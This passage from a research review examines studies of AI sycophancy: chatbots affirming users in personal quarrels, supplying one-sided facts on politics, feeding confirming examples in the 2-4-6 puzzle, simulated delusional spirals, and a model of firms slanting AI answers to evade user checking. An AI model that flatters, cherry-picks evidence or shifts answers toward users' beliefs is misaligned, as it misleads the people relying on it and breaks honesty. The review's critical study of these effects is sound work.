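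The null result seems unlikely to be due to a small sample. If the researchers divided participants evenly between the two AIs, they had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.17 standard deviations, which psychologists would call small. The neutral AI was also less likely than most neutral AIs to seem approving, because Ibrahim and colleagues had a model answer without taking a stance and then removed any remaining validating language in a second step.

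The two studies can both be right. Cheng and colleagues asked people how right they were and whether they would make amends, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues asked about blame and perspective-taking. A man who forgot his wife's birthday might decide after a chat that it was an understandable slip, without thinking any worse of her for being upset. The disapproving AI may also have produced much of the effect in Cheng and colleagues' study by prompting people to reconsider. If so, a neutral AI would leave people less willing to apologize than the disapproving AI did, and perhaps no more willing than a flattering one does. A study that measured how right people think they are and how willing they are to make amends after talking to affirming, neutral or disapproving AIs would show how much affirmation and disapproval each contribute.

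### Political opinions and self-ratings

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) report three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people in the United States. Hedrih (2026) describes the set-up in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 people rated their support for gun control and how certain they were, had a short chat with GPT-4o, and then gave both ratings again. One group talked to a version that affirmed their views, another to a version that questioned them, and a third to GPT-4o without special instructions. A control group talked to GPT-4o about owning dogs and cats.

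Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the affirming chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme by 2.68 percentage points, and the disagreeable one made them less extreme by 2.28 points, compared with the control group. The affirming chatbot also raised people's certainty by 4.04 points. These shifts are small, but they followed a single brief conversation on a subject most Americans have heard argued many times.

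The control group shows how much each chatbot contributed to the gap of about 5 points in extremity between the affirming and disagreeable versions. Affirmation accounts for a little over half. Without the control group, the researchers might have attributed the whole gap to sycophancy, so comparing a flattering AI only with a critical one can exaggerate the flattering one's effect. The split could be quite different for personal quarrels, where people have heard fewer of the counterarguments.

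GPT-4o without special instructions did not make people's views significantly more extreme, which surprised the researchers. The model may have been less sycophantic about gun control than it is about people's private lives, where users ask for support more openly. The result is reassuring about ordinary use, but the experiment could have missed a small increase, and it tested only one model and one topic. The second experiment repeated the design with 1,019 people, using GPT-5 and conversations about abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

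The third experiment, with 1,183 people, tested what makes an affirming chatbot persuasive. It used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, and both the affirming and the disagreeable chatbots came in two versions, one that supplied facts and one that only agreed or disagreed. When the chatbots supplied facts, people who talked to the affirming one ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who talked to the disagreeable one. Without facts, extremity did not differ between the two groups. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. For example, a gun-control supporter may enjoy hearing "you're right to care about this" without changing their opinion, but hearing five statistics in favour of gun control and none against it gives them new reasons to hold that opinion more strongly.

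This fits with some of what Cheng and colleagues found. In their first experiment, a warm tone made no difference to how right people felt, and in their live chats, the affirming AI rarely mentioned the other person's side. What a reply leaves out may matter more than how pleasant it sounds. If so, an assistant that stopped complimenting people could still mislead them by giving only the considerations in their favour. The baker from earlier would be no better informed by a sober list of reasons to leave her job than by hearing that her plan was brave.

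Rathje and colleagues also found that sycophantic chatbots made people more likely to rate themselves as better than average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy. The conversations were about political issues, so agreement on one subject seems to have improved people's opinion of themselves more generally. The word "overconfidence" in the paper's title goes somewhat further than this evidence, because the ratings don't show whether any particular person was wrong about their own intelligence. The effect may depend on the setting or the comparison. When Ibrahim and colleagues had people discuss personal problems with an AI for three weeks, a sycophantic AI did not significantly increase better-than-average ratings compared with a neutral one.

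## Does AI agreement distort beliefs and decisions?

An adviser's agreement is good evidence only if the adviser would probably have disagreed with someone who was wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes this precise:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(agree if right) / P(agree if wrong)

The prior and posterior odds express how likely a person is to be right before and after the adviser speaks. The fraction, called the likelihood ratio, is the factor by which one agreement multiplies the odds. If an honest adviser agrees with people 90% of the time when they are right and 30% of the time when they are wrong, each agreement multiplies the odds by 3. If a sycophantic adviser agrees 95% of the time when people are right and 90% of the time when they are wrong, each agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.06.

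| Adviser | Likelihood ratio | Chance of being right after one agreement | After three independent agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 3 | 75% | 96% |
| Sycophantic | 1.06 | 51% | 54% |

The table assumes that the person starts out 50% sure. Someone who mistakes the sycophant for an honest adviser will be 96% sure after three agreements, when 54% would be correct. This will happen often, because the sycophant agrees three times in a row with 73% of people who are wrong, while the honest adviser does so with fewer than 3%.

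Someone who knows how readily the sycophant agrees will barely change their mind when it does, so the damage comes from misjudging how readily it agrees. Asking the same chatbot again may not help, because its replies within a conversation are rarely independent. If the second and third agreements repeat the first, three agreements count as only one, even from an honest adviser, and the right answer is 75%.

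### Evidence chosen to fit the user's guess

Chatbots usually give examples and arguments along with a verdict, and these can be slanted too. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) analyzes what happens when a chatbot picks examples that fit the user's guess and the user takes them for a fair sample of the world.

Suppose 100 people are choosing between two explanations, A and B, and each thinks A is 60% likely. Batista and Griffiths assume that people propose explanations in proportion to how likely they find them, so 60 people ask a chatbot about A and 40 ask about B. The chatbot gives each person examples typical of the explanation they named. The 60 become nearly certain of A and the 40 nearly certain of B, but the group is no closer to the truth, because its average confidence in A is still 60% whichever explanation is true. An unbiased source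 would draw its examples from the world instead of from each person's guess, and would eventually lead all 100 people to the true explanation. The chatbot's users update correctly on their evidence but misunderstand where it came from, so this result doesn't require wishful thinking.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. People see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them. Many guess something like "even numbers going up by two" and test it with a sequence such as 8-10-12, which fits their guess but also fits many broader rules. In this version, the rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds with GPT-5.1, the 557 participants stated a guess and rated how likely it was to be correct, from 0 to 100. The researchers varied which sequences the chatbot showed after 2-4-6.

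| Sequences shown | Found the rule | Change in confidence, round 1 to round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Even numbers that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Even numbers that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| GPT-5.1's own choice | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

When GPT-5.1 had no instructions about which sequences to pick, it had much the same effect as a chatbot told to confirm the person's guess. A fifth group talked to a chatbot told to praise their thinking but given no instructions about sequences, and 11.8% of them found the rule. Praise therefore doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. People needed to see a sequence like 2-8-14, which breaks "going up by two" but obeys the rule.

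The results for confidence are stronger than those for discovery. The 5.7-point difference in discovery between fitting and contradicting sequences could be due to chance, and GPT-5.1's own choices did worse than contradicting sequences by a margin that was barely statistically significant. The large gap between 5.9% and 29.5% comes from a comparison the researchers had not planned. More people also dropped out of the random-sequence group, where 16% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% in the fitting-sequence group. But even if a sixth of the random-sequence group had left without finding the rule, its success rate would have been about 25%.

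About 70% of the people who saw random sequences and gave a final answer still missed the rule. Most of them had apparently learned that their first idea was wrong but hadn't found a better one, a modest improvement over being confident in a wrong answer. The experiment also had no group working without AI. People who work on Wason's puzzle alone tend to pick confirming sequences themselves, so GPT-5.1's users may have been no worse off than they would have been without it.

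### How a rational user could spiral into a false belief

In Batista and Griffiths's analysis, the chatbot responds to the user's guess. If the response makes the user more confident, the user may state the guess more firmly next time and receive still more support. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated this loop with an imaginary user who applies Bayes' rule perfectly. The user wants to know whether something is true, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts at 50%. Each round has four steps:

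1. The user states an opinion, choosing each side as often as their current belief suggests. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are safe says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot finds two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. If it is being impartial, it picks one at random. If it is being sycophantic, it reports whatever best supports the opinion the user just stated, and makes something up if neither fact does.
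4. The user updates on the report, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

A "catastrophic" spiral occurs if the user becomes at least 99% sure of the falsehood within 100 rounds. Each report multiplies the odds by 1.5 in one direction or the other (60% divided by 40%), so reaching that certainty takes twelve more reports for the falsehood than for the truth. The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy. Spirals occurred in fewer than 1% of conversations with an impartial chatbot, and were significantly more common even when only a tenth of the replies were sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the users spiralled and the other half became just as sure of the truth, because the chatbot supported whichever view the user expressed.

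The simulations show a higher risk of spiralling, but the risk never exceeds about one in two. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* is therefore wrong to describe the spiral as "structurally guaranteed".

Made-up claims can mislead people even without sycophancy, so Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that made up random claims regardless of the user's opinion. It caused fewer spirals than the sycophantic chatbot at every level, because random claims don't keep pushing users in the direction they have already started to go.

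Preventing the chatbot from inventing facts led to fewer spirals but did not eliminate them. Only 40% of the facts point towards the falsehood, but a chatbot with two facts to choose from will have at least one such fact in 64% of rounds, and a chatbot with five will have one in 92%. A real chatbot can draw on far more than five facts about most subjects. If the baker from earlier asks for examples of people who left their jobs and opened successful bakeries, a chatbot could list dozens of real ones without mentioning how many bakeries close.

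The simulated user, whom the title calls an "ideal Bayesian", wrongly assumes that the chatbot is impartial. Chandra and colleagues therefore also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and tries to estimate how often it is while judging the question. This user spiralled much less. The rate of spiralling was still above the impartial baseline when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, but it fell when sycophancy became frequent enough to be obvious. With this user, a chatbot limited to true facts caused more spirals than one that invented facts, probably because selective truths are harder to detect.

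Probability theory limits how often an informed user can become confident in a falsehood. If someone starts at even odds and their expectations about the possible chatbots are correct on average, they can become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations. Chandra and colleagues accept that some of the remaining increases in this rate are small, but point out that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

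The simulations can't show how common spirals are in practice, because they leave out friends, search engines and everything else that might correct a false belief. The researchers cite a benchmark in which 50% to 70% of AI responses were sycophantic, but that range may overstate the danger. Batista and Griffiths report that in the same benchmark, models abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases. Real chat logs from people with delusions provide some evidence for the loop itself. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) found that a statistical model in which users and chatbots influenced each other fitted those logs better than one in which the chatbot didn't influence the user.

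### Thirty decisions with and without AI

Conlon and Schwardmann found that chatting with a sycophantic AI moved people away from the direction they already leaned. This is the opposite of what would be expected if people behaved like the uninformed users in these simulations. The researchers recruited 1,510 American adults and gave each of them ten decisions from a set of 30. Some had a correct answer, such as calculating a tax bill. Others depended on preferences or values, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger, or how to split $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund. Most of the decisions affected what participants earned. The set came from an earlier study, so the researchers could not pick tasks that suited a particular result.

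Participants first said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount". They then decided without a chat, or after chatting for about three minutes with either an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one. Each participant experienced all three conditions on different tasks. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, and the more sycophantic one had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning.

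The main measure was the gap between the final choices of people who initially leaned in opposite directions. Without a chat, this gap averaged 1.03 standard deviations.

| | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| How much likelier it was to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning | 29 points | 59 points |
| Share of its arguments that supported the leaning | 62% | 77% |
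| Change in the gap, compared with no chat | −0.22 standard deviations | −0.03 standard deviations |

The ordinary chatbot favoured the user's side but still closed about a fifth of the gap, with both groups moving towards each other by similar amounts. The more sycophantic chatbot produced a change of −0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the margin of error makes an average widening of more than about 0.04 standard deviations unlikely. So the extra sycophancy removed most of the convergence but did not drive people further apart than they would have been without AI.

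The ordinary chatbot narrowed the estimated gap in 25 of the 30 tasks, and the narrowing was at least marginally significant in 10 of them. Only one task, on what people would pay for two bags of coffee, showed a marginally significant widening, and one such result among 30 could easily be due to chance. Conlon and Schwardmann found no reliable difference between moral and non-moral tasks, or between tasks with and without a correct answer.

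Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 experts, mainly in economics, psychology and computer science, to predict the effect of a sycophantic chatbot on these tasks. While 82.3% predicted that it would make people diverge, only 10% predicted convergence at least as large as the experiment found. The survey defined sycophancy just before asking for predictions, which may have made them more pessimistic.

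People can converge on a bad answer as well as a good one. On the tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot made people more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations. The other tasks have no correct answer to check against, so if a generous person and a cautious one both move towards giving away $1.25, neither has necessarily made a better decision. The chatbot may simply have drawn both towards its own view.

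The conversations offer some clues to the cause. People converged more when the chatbot stated more objective facts and less when a larger share of its arguments supported their leaning. This share predicted convergence better than how flattering the chatbot sounded. Similarly, in the political conversations in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, one-sided facts changed attitudes more than validation did. Longer chats did not bring more convergence, so extra thinking time is probably not the explanation.

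Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other AI models, and all of them gave more supporting than opposing arguments. About three-quarters were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and none matched the more sycophantic version, which participants liked slightly less. The researchers found no trend towards greater sycophancy since 2024.

### Do users discount the flattery?

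Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect chatbots to lean their way and adjust for it. In their mathematical model, the chatbot has an honest estimate of the best choice and shifts it towards the user's side by some amount, the slant. Users subtract the slant they expect, and then move part of the way towards what remains. The resulting change in the gap between two users with opposite leanings is:

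change in gap = w × [2 × (actual slant − expected slant) − starting gap]

Here w is the weight that users give to the advice, from 0 to 1. Suppose two people are deciding how much of $1,000 to put in a stock fund. One leans towards $700 and the other towards $300, so they start $400 apart. The chatbot's honest estimate is $500 for both, and w is 0.25.

| Actual slant | Expected slant | Chatbot suggests | Final choices | Gap |
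|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $100 | $600 and $400 | $650 and $350 | $300 |
| $100 | $0 | $600 and $400 | $675 and $325 | $350 |
| $200 | $0 | $700 and $300 | $700 and $300 | $400 |
| $300 | $0 | $800 and $200 | $725 and $275 | $450 |

Users who correctly anticipate a chatbot's slant can work out the honest estimate, so they converge as much as they would with an unbiased adviser. Users who underestimate the slant should converge less. Consistent with this, participants converged less with the more sycophantic version, and those who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less often, perhaps because they had learned from experience what to expect.

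But people can converge without discounting the chatbot's suggestions. In the table's second row, users trust the chatbot and still end up closer together, because even its slanted suggestions are less extreme than what they had in mind. Trusting users move apart only if the chatbot suggests something more extreme than their own position. The evidence for discounting is indirect, because the experiment did not measure how much slant people expected, and frequent AI users may differ from other people in many ways.

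In the third row, the chatbot repeats each user's position back to them. Neither person changes their choice, but both become more confident because they treat the echo as a second opinion. Data on choices alone would not reveal this effect. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people became more confident after talking to the ordinary chatbot. They also became more accurate on tasks with a correct answer, so some of that confidence was justified. It is hard to say whether the added confidence was justified on questions of preference.

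Users may also find it hard to learn how much to discount an AI's answers. In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, the economists Cheng and Reshidi (2026) consider a company that wants its AI to look as reliable on every topic as it is on the topics the company advertises. If users check every answer equally often, the company does best by making the AI exaggerate, because a well-informed source tends to give bolder answers. If users check surprising answers much more than expected ones, the company does better by moving some answers towards what users already believe, because users are then less likely to check them and notice the AI's weakness. Cheng and Reshidi assume these checking habits rather than measure them. But if people check this way, they will catch more of the errors that surprise them than of the errors they agree with, and may conclude that the AI is less slanted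 than it is.

### What could reconcile the results?

The results conflict partly because the studies used different comparison groups. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot, while Batista and Griffiths compared an ordinary chatbot with a source of random examples, so the results can both be right. Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic chatbot produced less convergence than their ordinary one, so an unbiased chatbot might have produced more than the ordinary one.

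In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with an ordinary, accuracy-focused, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic AI. They changed their opinion ratings in 36% to 39% of discussions with each AI. Their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-focused AI, 3.6% with the ordinary one, 7.0% with the mildly sycophantic one and 9.7% with the strongly sycophantic one, so people did not consistently lose confidence less often as sycophancy increased. The study had no group without AI, and its overall test for differences in lost confidence was of borderline statistical significance.

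The studies also differ in whether the AI tells people anything they need to know. One of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks asked for a company's 2026 earnings and supplied a formula. Someone leaning towards a high forecast might hear several arguments for optimism, but if the chatbot also works through the formula and gets $84,000, they have the answer. In the number puzzle, people needed to see a sequence that contradicted their guess, and a chatbot that offers only examples that fit the guess never supplies one. This can't be the whole explanation, because Conlon and Schwardmann found similar convergence on questions without a correct answer. There, the chatbot may still have raised points people had overlooked, since 38% of its arguments went against the user's leaning.

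Sycophancy does more damage when it leads an AI to withhold a correction. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students to fix two faulty machine-learning programs, one with each of two chatbots. Both chatbots received a list of the student's misconceptions, which one affirmed and the other corrected. With the affirming chatbot, students corrected fewer of their false beliefs, built worse programs and over-relied on unhelpful advice in 47.4% of interactions, compared with 3% with the correcting one. The sample was small, and the correcting chatbot had an unusual advantage because the researchers had used the solutions to identify the misconceptions. No students worked without a chatbot, so the study also can't show whether the affirming one was worse than no help.

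The stakes may matter as well. Most people care little about how to split a few dollars or forecast a company's earnings, so they lose little by changing their minds. Someone who has quarrelled with a sister, or told everyone about a plan to open a bakery, has more reason to accept arguments on their own side. They also have more to lose from a mistake, which could make them check more carefully. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may reinforce people's choices more when their identity is involved. The quarrel experiments by Cheng and colleagues had personal stakes but no group without AI, so they can't show whether an ordinary chatbot leaves people in a dispute better or worse off than thinking alone.

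The spiral that Chandra and colleagues describe takes time to develop. Their simulated users discussed one question for up to 100 rounds, while Conlon and Schwardmann's participants chatted for about three minutes before moving on to an unrelated task. The experiment's average results could also hide rare spirals. It included about 5,000 conversations with the ordinary chatbot, and if one in a thousand had led to a spiral, those five cases would hardly have changed the average.

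## Do people notice AI flattery, prefer it and follow it?

People who know how readily a chatbot agrees with everyone can discount its agreement with them, and many do know this in a general way. Stanford quotes Dan Jurafsky, the senior author of the quarrel experiments, as saying that users are aware that AI models flatter them. The researchers were surprised that users don't realize the flattery is making them more self-centred and "morally dogmatic". People also find flattery harder to spot in their own conversations, where the praise often concerns something they already half believe.

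### Agreement that passes for fairness

People seem quicker to see bias in an AI that opposes them than in one that supports them. In the political conversations in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, participants viewed the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased, although both had instructions to favour one side. For example, a supporter of gun control may accept five statistics in its favour as a neutral summary of the facts but see bias in a list of five against it.

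In the quarrel experiments, participants often described the affirming AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest", according to Cheng and colleagues. But they rated the disapproving AI as objective at the same rate, Stanford reports. This may be because Cheng and colleagues measured perceived objectivity in an experiment about imagined conflicts. Participants were defending a stranger's behaviour, so they had less reason to resent criticism than someone whose politics a chatbot had just questioned.

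According to Stanford, the equal ratings suggest that users could not tell when an AI was being overly agreeable. The ratings don't quite show that, because someone who thinks they are right can notice that a chatbot agrees with everything they say and still call it objective. Affirmation had a larger effect on people who considered the adviser more objective. But they judged its objectivity after reading the reply, so some may have called it objective because it had already convinced them.

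When researchers ask people directly whether a chatbot adapted to them, people notice only a little. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. One version began with a balanced view and moved towards the user's opinion, while another stayed balanced. Participants then rated their agreement with statements such as "The AI chatbot appeared to adjust its opinions to match mine" from 1 to 7. The average was 4.0, or undecided, for the chatbot that stayed balanced and only slightly higher, 4.6, for the one that shifted.

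The chatbot had instructions to adjust to everybody, whether or not their arguments were valid, but some participants who noticed its agreement thought they had earned it. One man wrote that it seemed to agree with him because of the good points he was making about driverless cars, not because of its programming. Another thought it "totally fine for an AI to adjust" when the user has valid arguments. The baker from earlier could make the same mistake by believing that her plan deserved to be called brave, even if she knew that chatbots say this about most plans.

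### How users catch it

People who notice a chatbot flattering them often test it against something they already know. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT in the second half of 2025. The simplest clue users mentioned was stock praise, such as "Beautiful" or "Perfect" at the start of a reply to an ordinary question. Other users ran small experiments. One, who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up, proposed deliberately weak business ideas and found that it endorsed them all. Others put the same question to Claude or Gemini, or noticed that ChatGPT reversed its answer when they changed the wording.

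These checks take effort, and most work best when the user has some independent idea of the right answer. The start-up founder knew which ideas were bad, but someone asking whether they treated a friend fairly usually has no answer of their own to compare with the chatbot's. Chatbots also seem to overpraise most on this kind of question.

Forum users disagreed about whether flattery is a problem. Noshin and colleagues estimate that about 9.5% of the discussions expressed serious concern about it and 10% expressed positive feelings. Some users complained that praise for everything made the chatbot's feedback worthless, and one lost all motivation for a project after realizing that their confidence in it was based on flattery. Others, including a self-described mental health practitioner, defended the affirming style as a comfort to people in distress. The percentages are rough because the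 method, counting words on prepared lists, can miss sarcasm. They also don't measure how many users notice flattery, because the researchers found the posts by searching for words related to sycophancy, which people who had never noticed it were unlikely to use.

Some users responded by switching to another chatbot or by no longer discussing personal matters with AI. One learned to skim past the compliments to "where the actual content starts", but skipping the praise doesn't remove any slant in the content. MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy, describes a project by two researchers, Zuo and Raux, that separates verbal sycophancy (flattery, reassurance and tone) from numerical sycophancy, in which the AI moves its answer away from the facts and towards the user's belief. For example, a chatbot might value a house at $380,000 instead of $350,000 because the owner hopes it is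 worth $400,000.

### Do people prefer a flattering AI?

People prefer an AI that takes their side to one that disapproves of them. In the quarrel experiments, participants who received affirming replies rated the quality of those replies 9% to 15% higher than participants who received disapproving ones. They also trusted the AI's competence 6% to 8% more and its integrity 6% to 9% more, and were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. After the live chats about real conflicts, these differences were 0.43 to 0.61 points on a seven-point scale.

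Part of this gap probably reflects dislike of the disapproving AI rather than the appeal of affirmation, but the experiments can't separate the two because they didn't include a neutral AI. Most people would think less of a chatbot that criticized them, even politely, for eight rounds about a quarrel with their sister.

Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people each describe a personal situation and hold a three-turn conversation with each of three AIs, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. Participants knew the AIs only as Models A, B and C, and then picked the one they would most like to continue talking to. The sycophantic AI won 54.6% of the choices, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Nearly half of the participants chose one of the other two, which received about 25% and 20%, as the reported test statistic implies.

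Compared with people who chose the challenging AI, those who chose the flattering one were more likely to say that it had understood them best, and they found their choice easier to talk to. They were no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. In a separate experiment by the same team with 391 people, a sycophantic AI scored higher than a neutral one for emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations) and for making people feel valued (by 0.73), but about the same for practical advice and new perspectives. This suggests that many people who prefer a flattering AI enjoy talking to it more but don't think its advice is better.

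When asked in advance, people say they want something different from AI. Ibrahim and colleagues asked another group how important different kinds of support were. People wanted understanding and reassurance much more from someone close to them than from an AI, and wanted information about equally from both. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* cites an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they hoped to see in AI. People may mean this and still enjoy a chatbot that agrees with them, especially if they don't notice that it is less truthful.

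### Would people like even more flattery?

The flattering AIs in these experiments beat critical or neutral ones, but the assistants people normally use already flatter to some degree. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* included an ordinary assistant of this kind. Its 200 participants rated the AI on five-point scales after the policy discussions described earlier. Separately, the researchers tested how often each version still answered factual questions correctly after a simulated user had repeatedly argued for a wrong answer.

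| Version | Right answers after pushback | Respect, compared with the objective AI | Satisfaction, compared with the objective AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

Participants found the objective AI less respectful and less satisfying than every other version, and trusted it less than the ordinary AI. But they did not rate either sycophantic version reliably higher than the ordinary AI. Accuracy fell from the objective AI to the ordinary one, and fell further with the sycophantic versions.

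Participants were discussing matters of opinion and never saw the accuracy results, so they did not knowingly choose inaccuracy. They may also have rated the objective AI lower for its manner of disagreeing rather than the disagreement itself. It was instructed to stay respectful but also to point out problems in the user's reasoning, and the study didn't vary tone separately. An AI that explained the same objections more warmly might have narrowed the gap in ratings.

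With about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed a difference of a third of a point between the ordinary assistant and the sycophantic ones. Conlon and Schwardmann could detect much smaller differences because they had ratings of about 10,000 conversations. After each chat, participants rated from 1 to 5 how useful and enjoyable it was, and said whether they wanted the same chatbot again for a later task. A small random share of participants had their choice carried out, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly.

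| | More sycophantic instead of ordinary | GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (1–5) | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment (1–5) | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Wanting the same chatbot again | −1.5 percentage points | +5.6 percentage points |

Extra sycophancy made the chatbot less popular, but only by a tiny amount. The drop in people's desire to use the same chatbot again was only marginally significant, but the results make it unlikely that people wanted more flattery on these tasks. Switching to a newer model had more than twice as large an effect on every measure. Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that existing models may already supply about as much validation as users want.

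Together, the two studies support the idea that people like some validation but not ever more of it. The evidence is stronger that people prefer the ordinary assistant to a blunt one than that they like a more sycophantic one less. Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic chatbot also mentioned fewer facts and gave the right answer less often on tasks that had one, so people may have disliked the lack of information rather than the extra flattery. Participants were also looking for help. They were keener to discuss a task with AI when it was complex or had a correct answer, and less keen when it involved a moral choice.

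People may tolerate more flattery in personal conversations. Someone who has just been through a break-up may care more about feeling understood than about new facts, and Ibrahim and colleagues' participants chose the sycophantic AI largely because it made them feel understood. But the experiment didn't include an ordinary assistant, and its neutral AI, which had the validating language removed, may have seemed colder than the chatbots people are used to. The 54.6% therefore shows a preference for validation over very little validation, but the experiment didn't test whether people want more than they already get from chatbots.

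People may like agreement in itself or mistake it for accuracy. *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, an experiment registered in 2026, could help to show which. Participants answer 40 multiple-choice questions and see an AI's response to 30 of them. They estimate how likely the AI is to be right, with a reward for accuracy, and give its response up to five stars. The researchers vary when participants learn the correct answers. If people who already know the answer still give more stars to an AI that wrongly agreed with them, they must value the agreement itself. If they don't, better information about accuracy might be enough to change what they prefer.

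### Liking an AI without obeying it

People can like an AI agent without following its advice. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) describes four experiments by the psychologist Sidney Scott-Sharoni that compared humanlike and robotic AI agents. In the first, people answered trivia questions, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. The more humanlike they found the agent, the less often they changed their answer to match it. In the second, people made moral choices, such as what to do when a restaurant undercharges them. They liked a humanlike voice agent better but followed a robotic one more.

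The third experiment used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. People cooperated less over time with the humanlike agent, while their cooperation with the robotic one stayed steady. In the fourth experiment, a self-driving car simulation, people did not consistently obey either agent.

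Scott-Sharoni attributes this to automation bias. People tend to see machines as more objective than humans, so an agent that sounds like a machine has more authority. The experiments show that making an AI more likeable doesn't necessarily make people follow it. They can't show that praise weakens obedience, because they varied how human the agents seemed, not how much they flattered. Whether greater obedience is good depends on the advice, since people who obey a robotic agent more readily will also obey more of its mistakes.

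The quarrel experiments found a similar difference between trust and influence. When participants thought a person rather than an AI had written the reply, they trusted its author's integrity 1.09 points more and were 0.67 points more willing to return. But the reply influenced their view of the quarrel about as much in both cases. People who say they don't much trust AI advice may still be influenced by it.

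### Friendliness can expose flattery

Sun and Wang varied whether the chatbot was friendly, using warm, enthusiastic language, or neutral, and whether it shifted towards the user's opinion. Participants then rated how authentic the chatbot seemed, from 1 to 7.

| | Stayed balanced | Shifted towards the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly tone | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral tone | 3.71 | 4.09 |

Participants found a friendly chatbot less authentic when it shifted its opinions (a drop of 0.48 points), and some complained of a "yes man". The same behaviour made a neutral chatbot seem more authentic (a rise of 0.38 points). The overall pattern is only just statistically significant, and judging from the reported standard errors, neither change would be significant alone.

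Cheng and colleagues found weak evidence of the same pattern. Affirmation raised people's trust in the AI's integrity by 0.57 points less when the reply sounded warm and human than when it sounded machine-like. This result was also barely significant, and tone did not change how affirmation affected people's trust in the AI's competence, their ratings of the reply or their willingness to return. Still, both studies, which used different topics, suggest that agreement looks more suspicious when it is obviously warm.

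University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026) interprets Sun and Wang's results as showing that a chatbot's shifting opinions are much less noticeable without compliments. This is plausible, but the authenticity ratings don't directly test whether participants noticed the shifts. Participants may have noticed a neutral chatbot moving toward their view and taken this as a sign that it was listening. Either way, removing the compliments from an assistant that still adjusts its answers to match users' views could make people trust those answers more.

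The effect on trust is less certain than the effect on authenticity. Sun and Wang infer it from a statistical model in which sycophancy changes authenticity, which in turn changes trust. They measured authenticity and trust after the same short chat, so people who already trusted the chatbot may have rated it as more authentic for that reason. In the other direction, sycophancy reduced reactance, the annoyance and resistance people feel when someone seems to be pushing them, and lower reactance went with greater trust in the chatbot's competence. A friendly chatbot that always agrees may therefore seem less annoying but also less sincere.

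None of this detectably changed people's opinions about self-driving cars. The average change could hide a real effect, because a sycophantic chatbot would make supporters more positive and opponents more negative, and these shifts would cancel out. But most people changed their rating by no more than one point in either direction on a seven-point scale. The conversations were also brief, as the whole session took about six minutes on average.

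### Does flattery make people follow advice?

Flattery might help an AI persuade people by making criticism easier to accept, as when a manager praises a report before listing its faults. If so, opposing arguments should have more influence when a chatbot also gives plenty of supporting ones. Conlon and Schwardmann found no evidence of this in the conversations they studied, or that supporting arguments made people respond more to objective facts.

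This was a weak test of praise, because the "sugar" consisted of arguments for the user's side rather than compliments. The chatbot also chose its arguments in response to what each person wrote, so the result is only a correlation. But on the separate measure of flattery, people also moved less from their initial leaning when the chatbot flattered them more. Confident users may have drawn more flattery and would have kept their choice anyway, but there is no sign that compliments made people more open to the other side.

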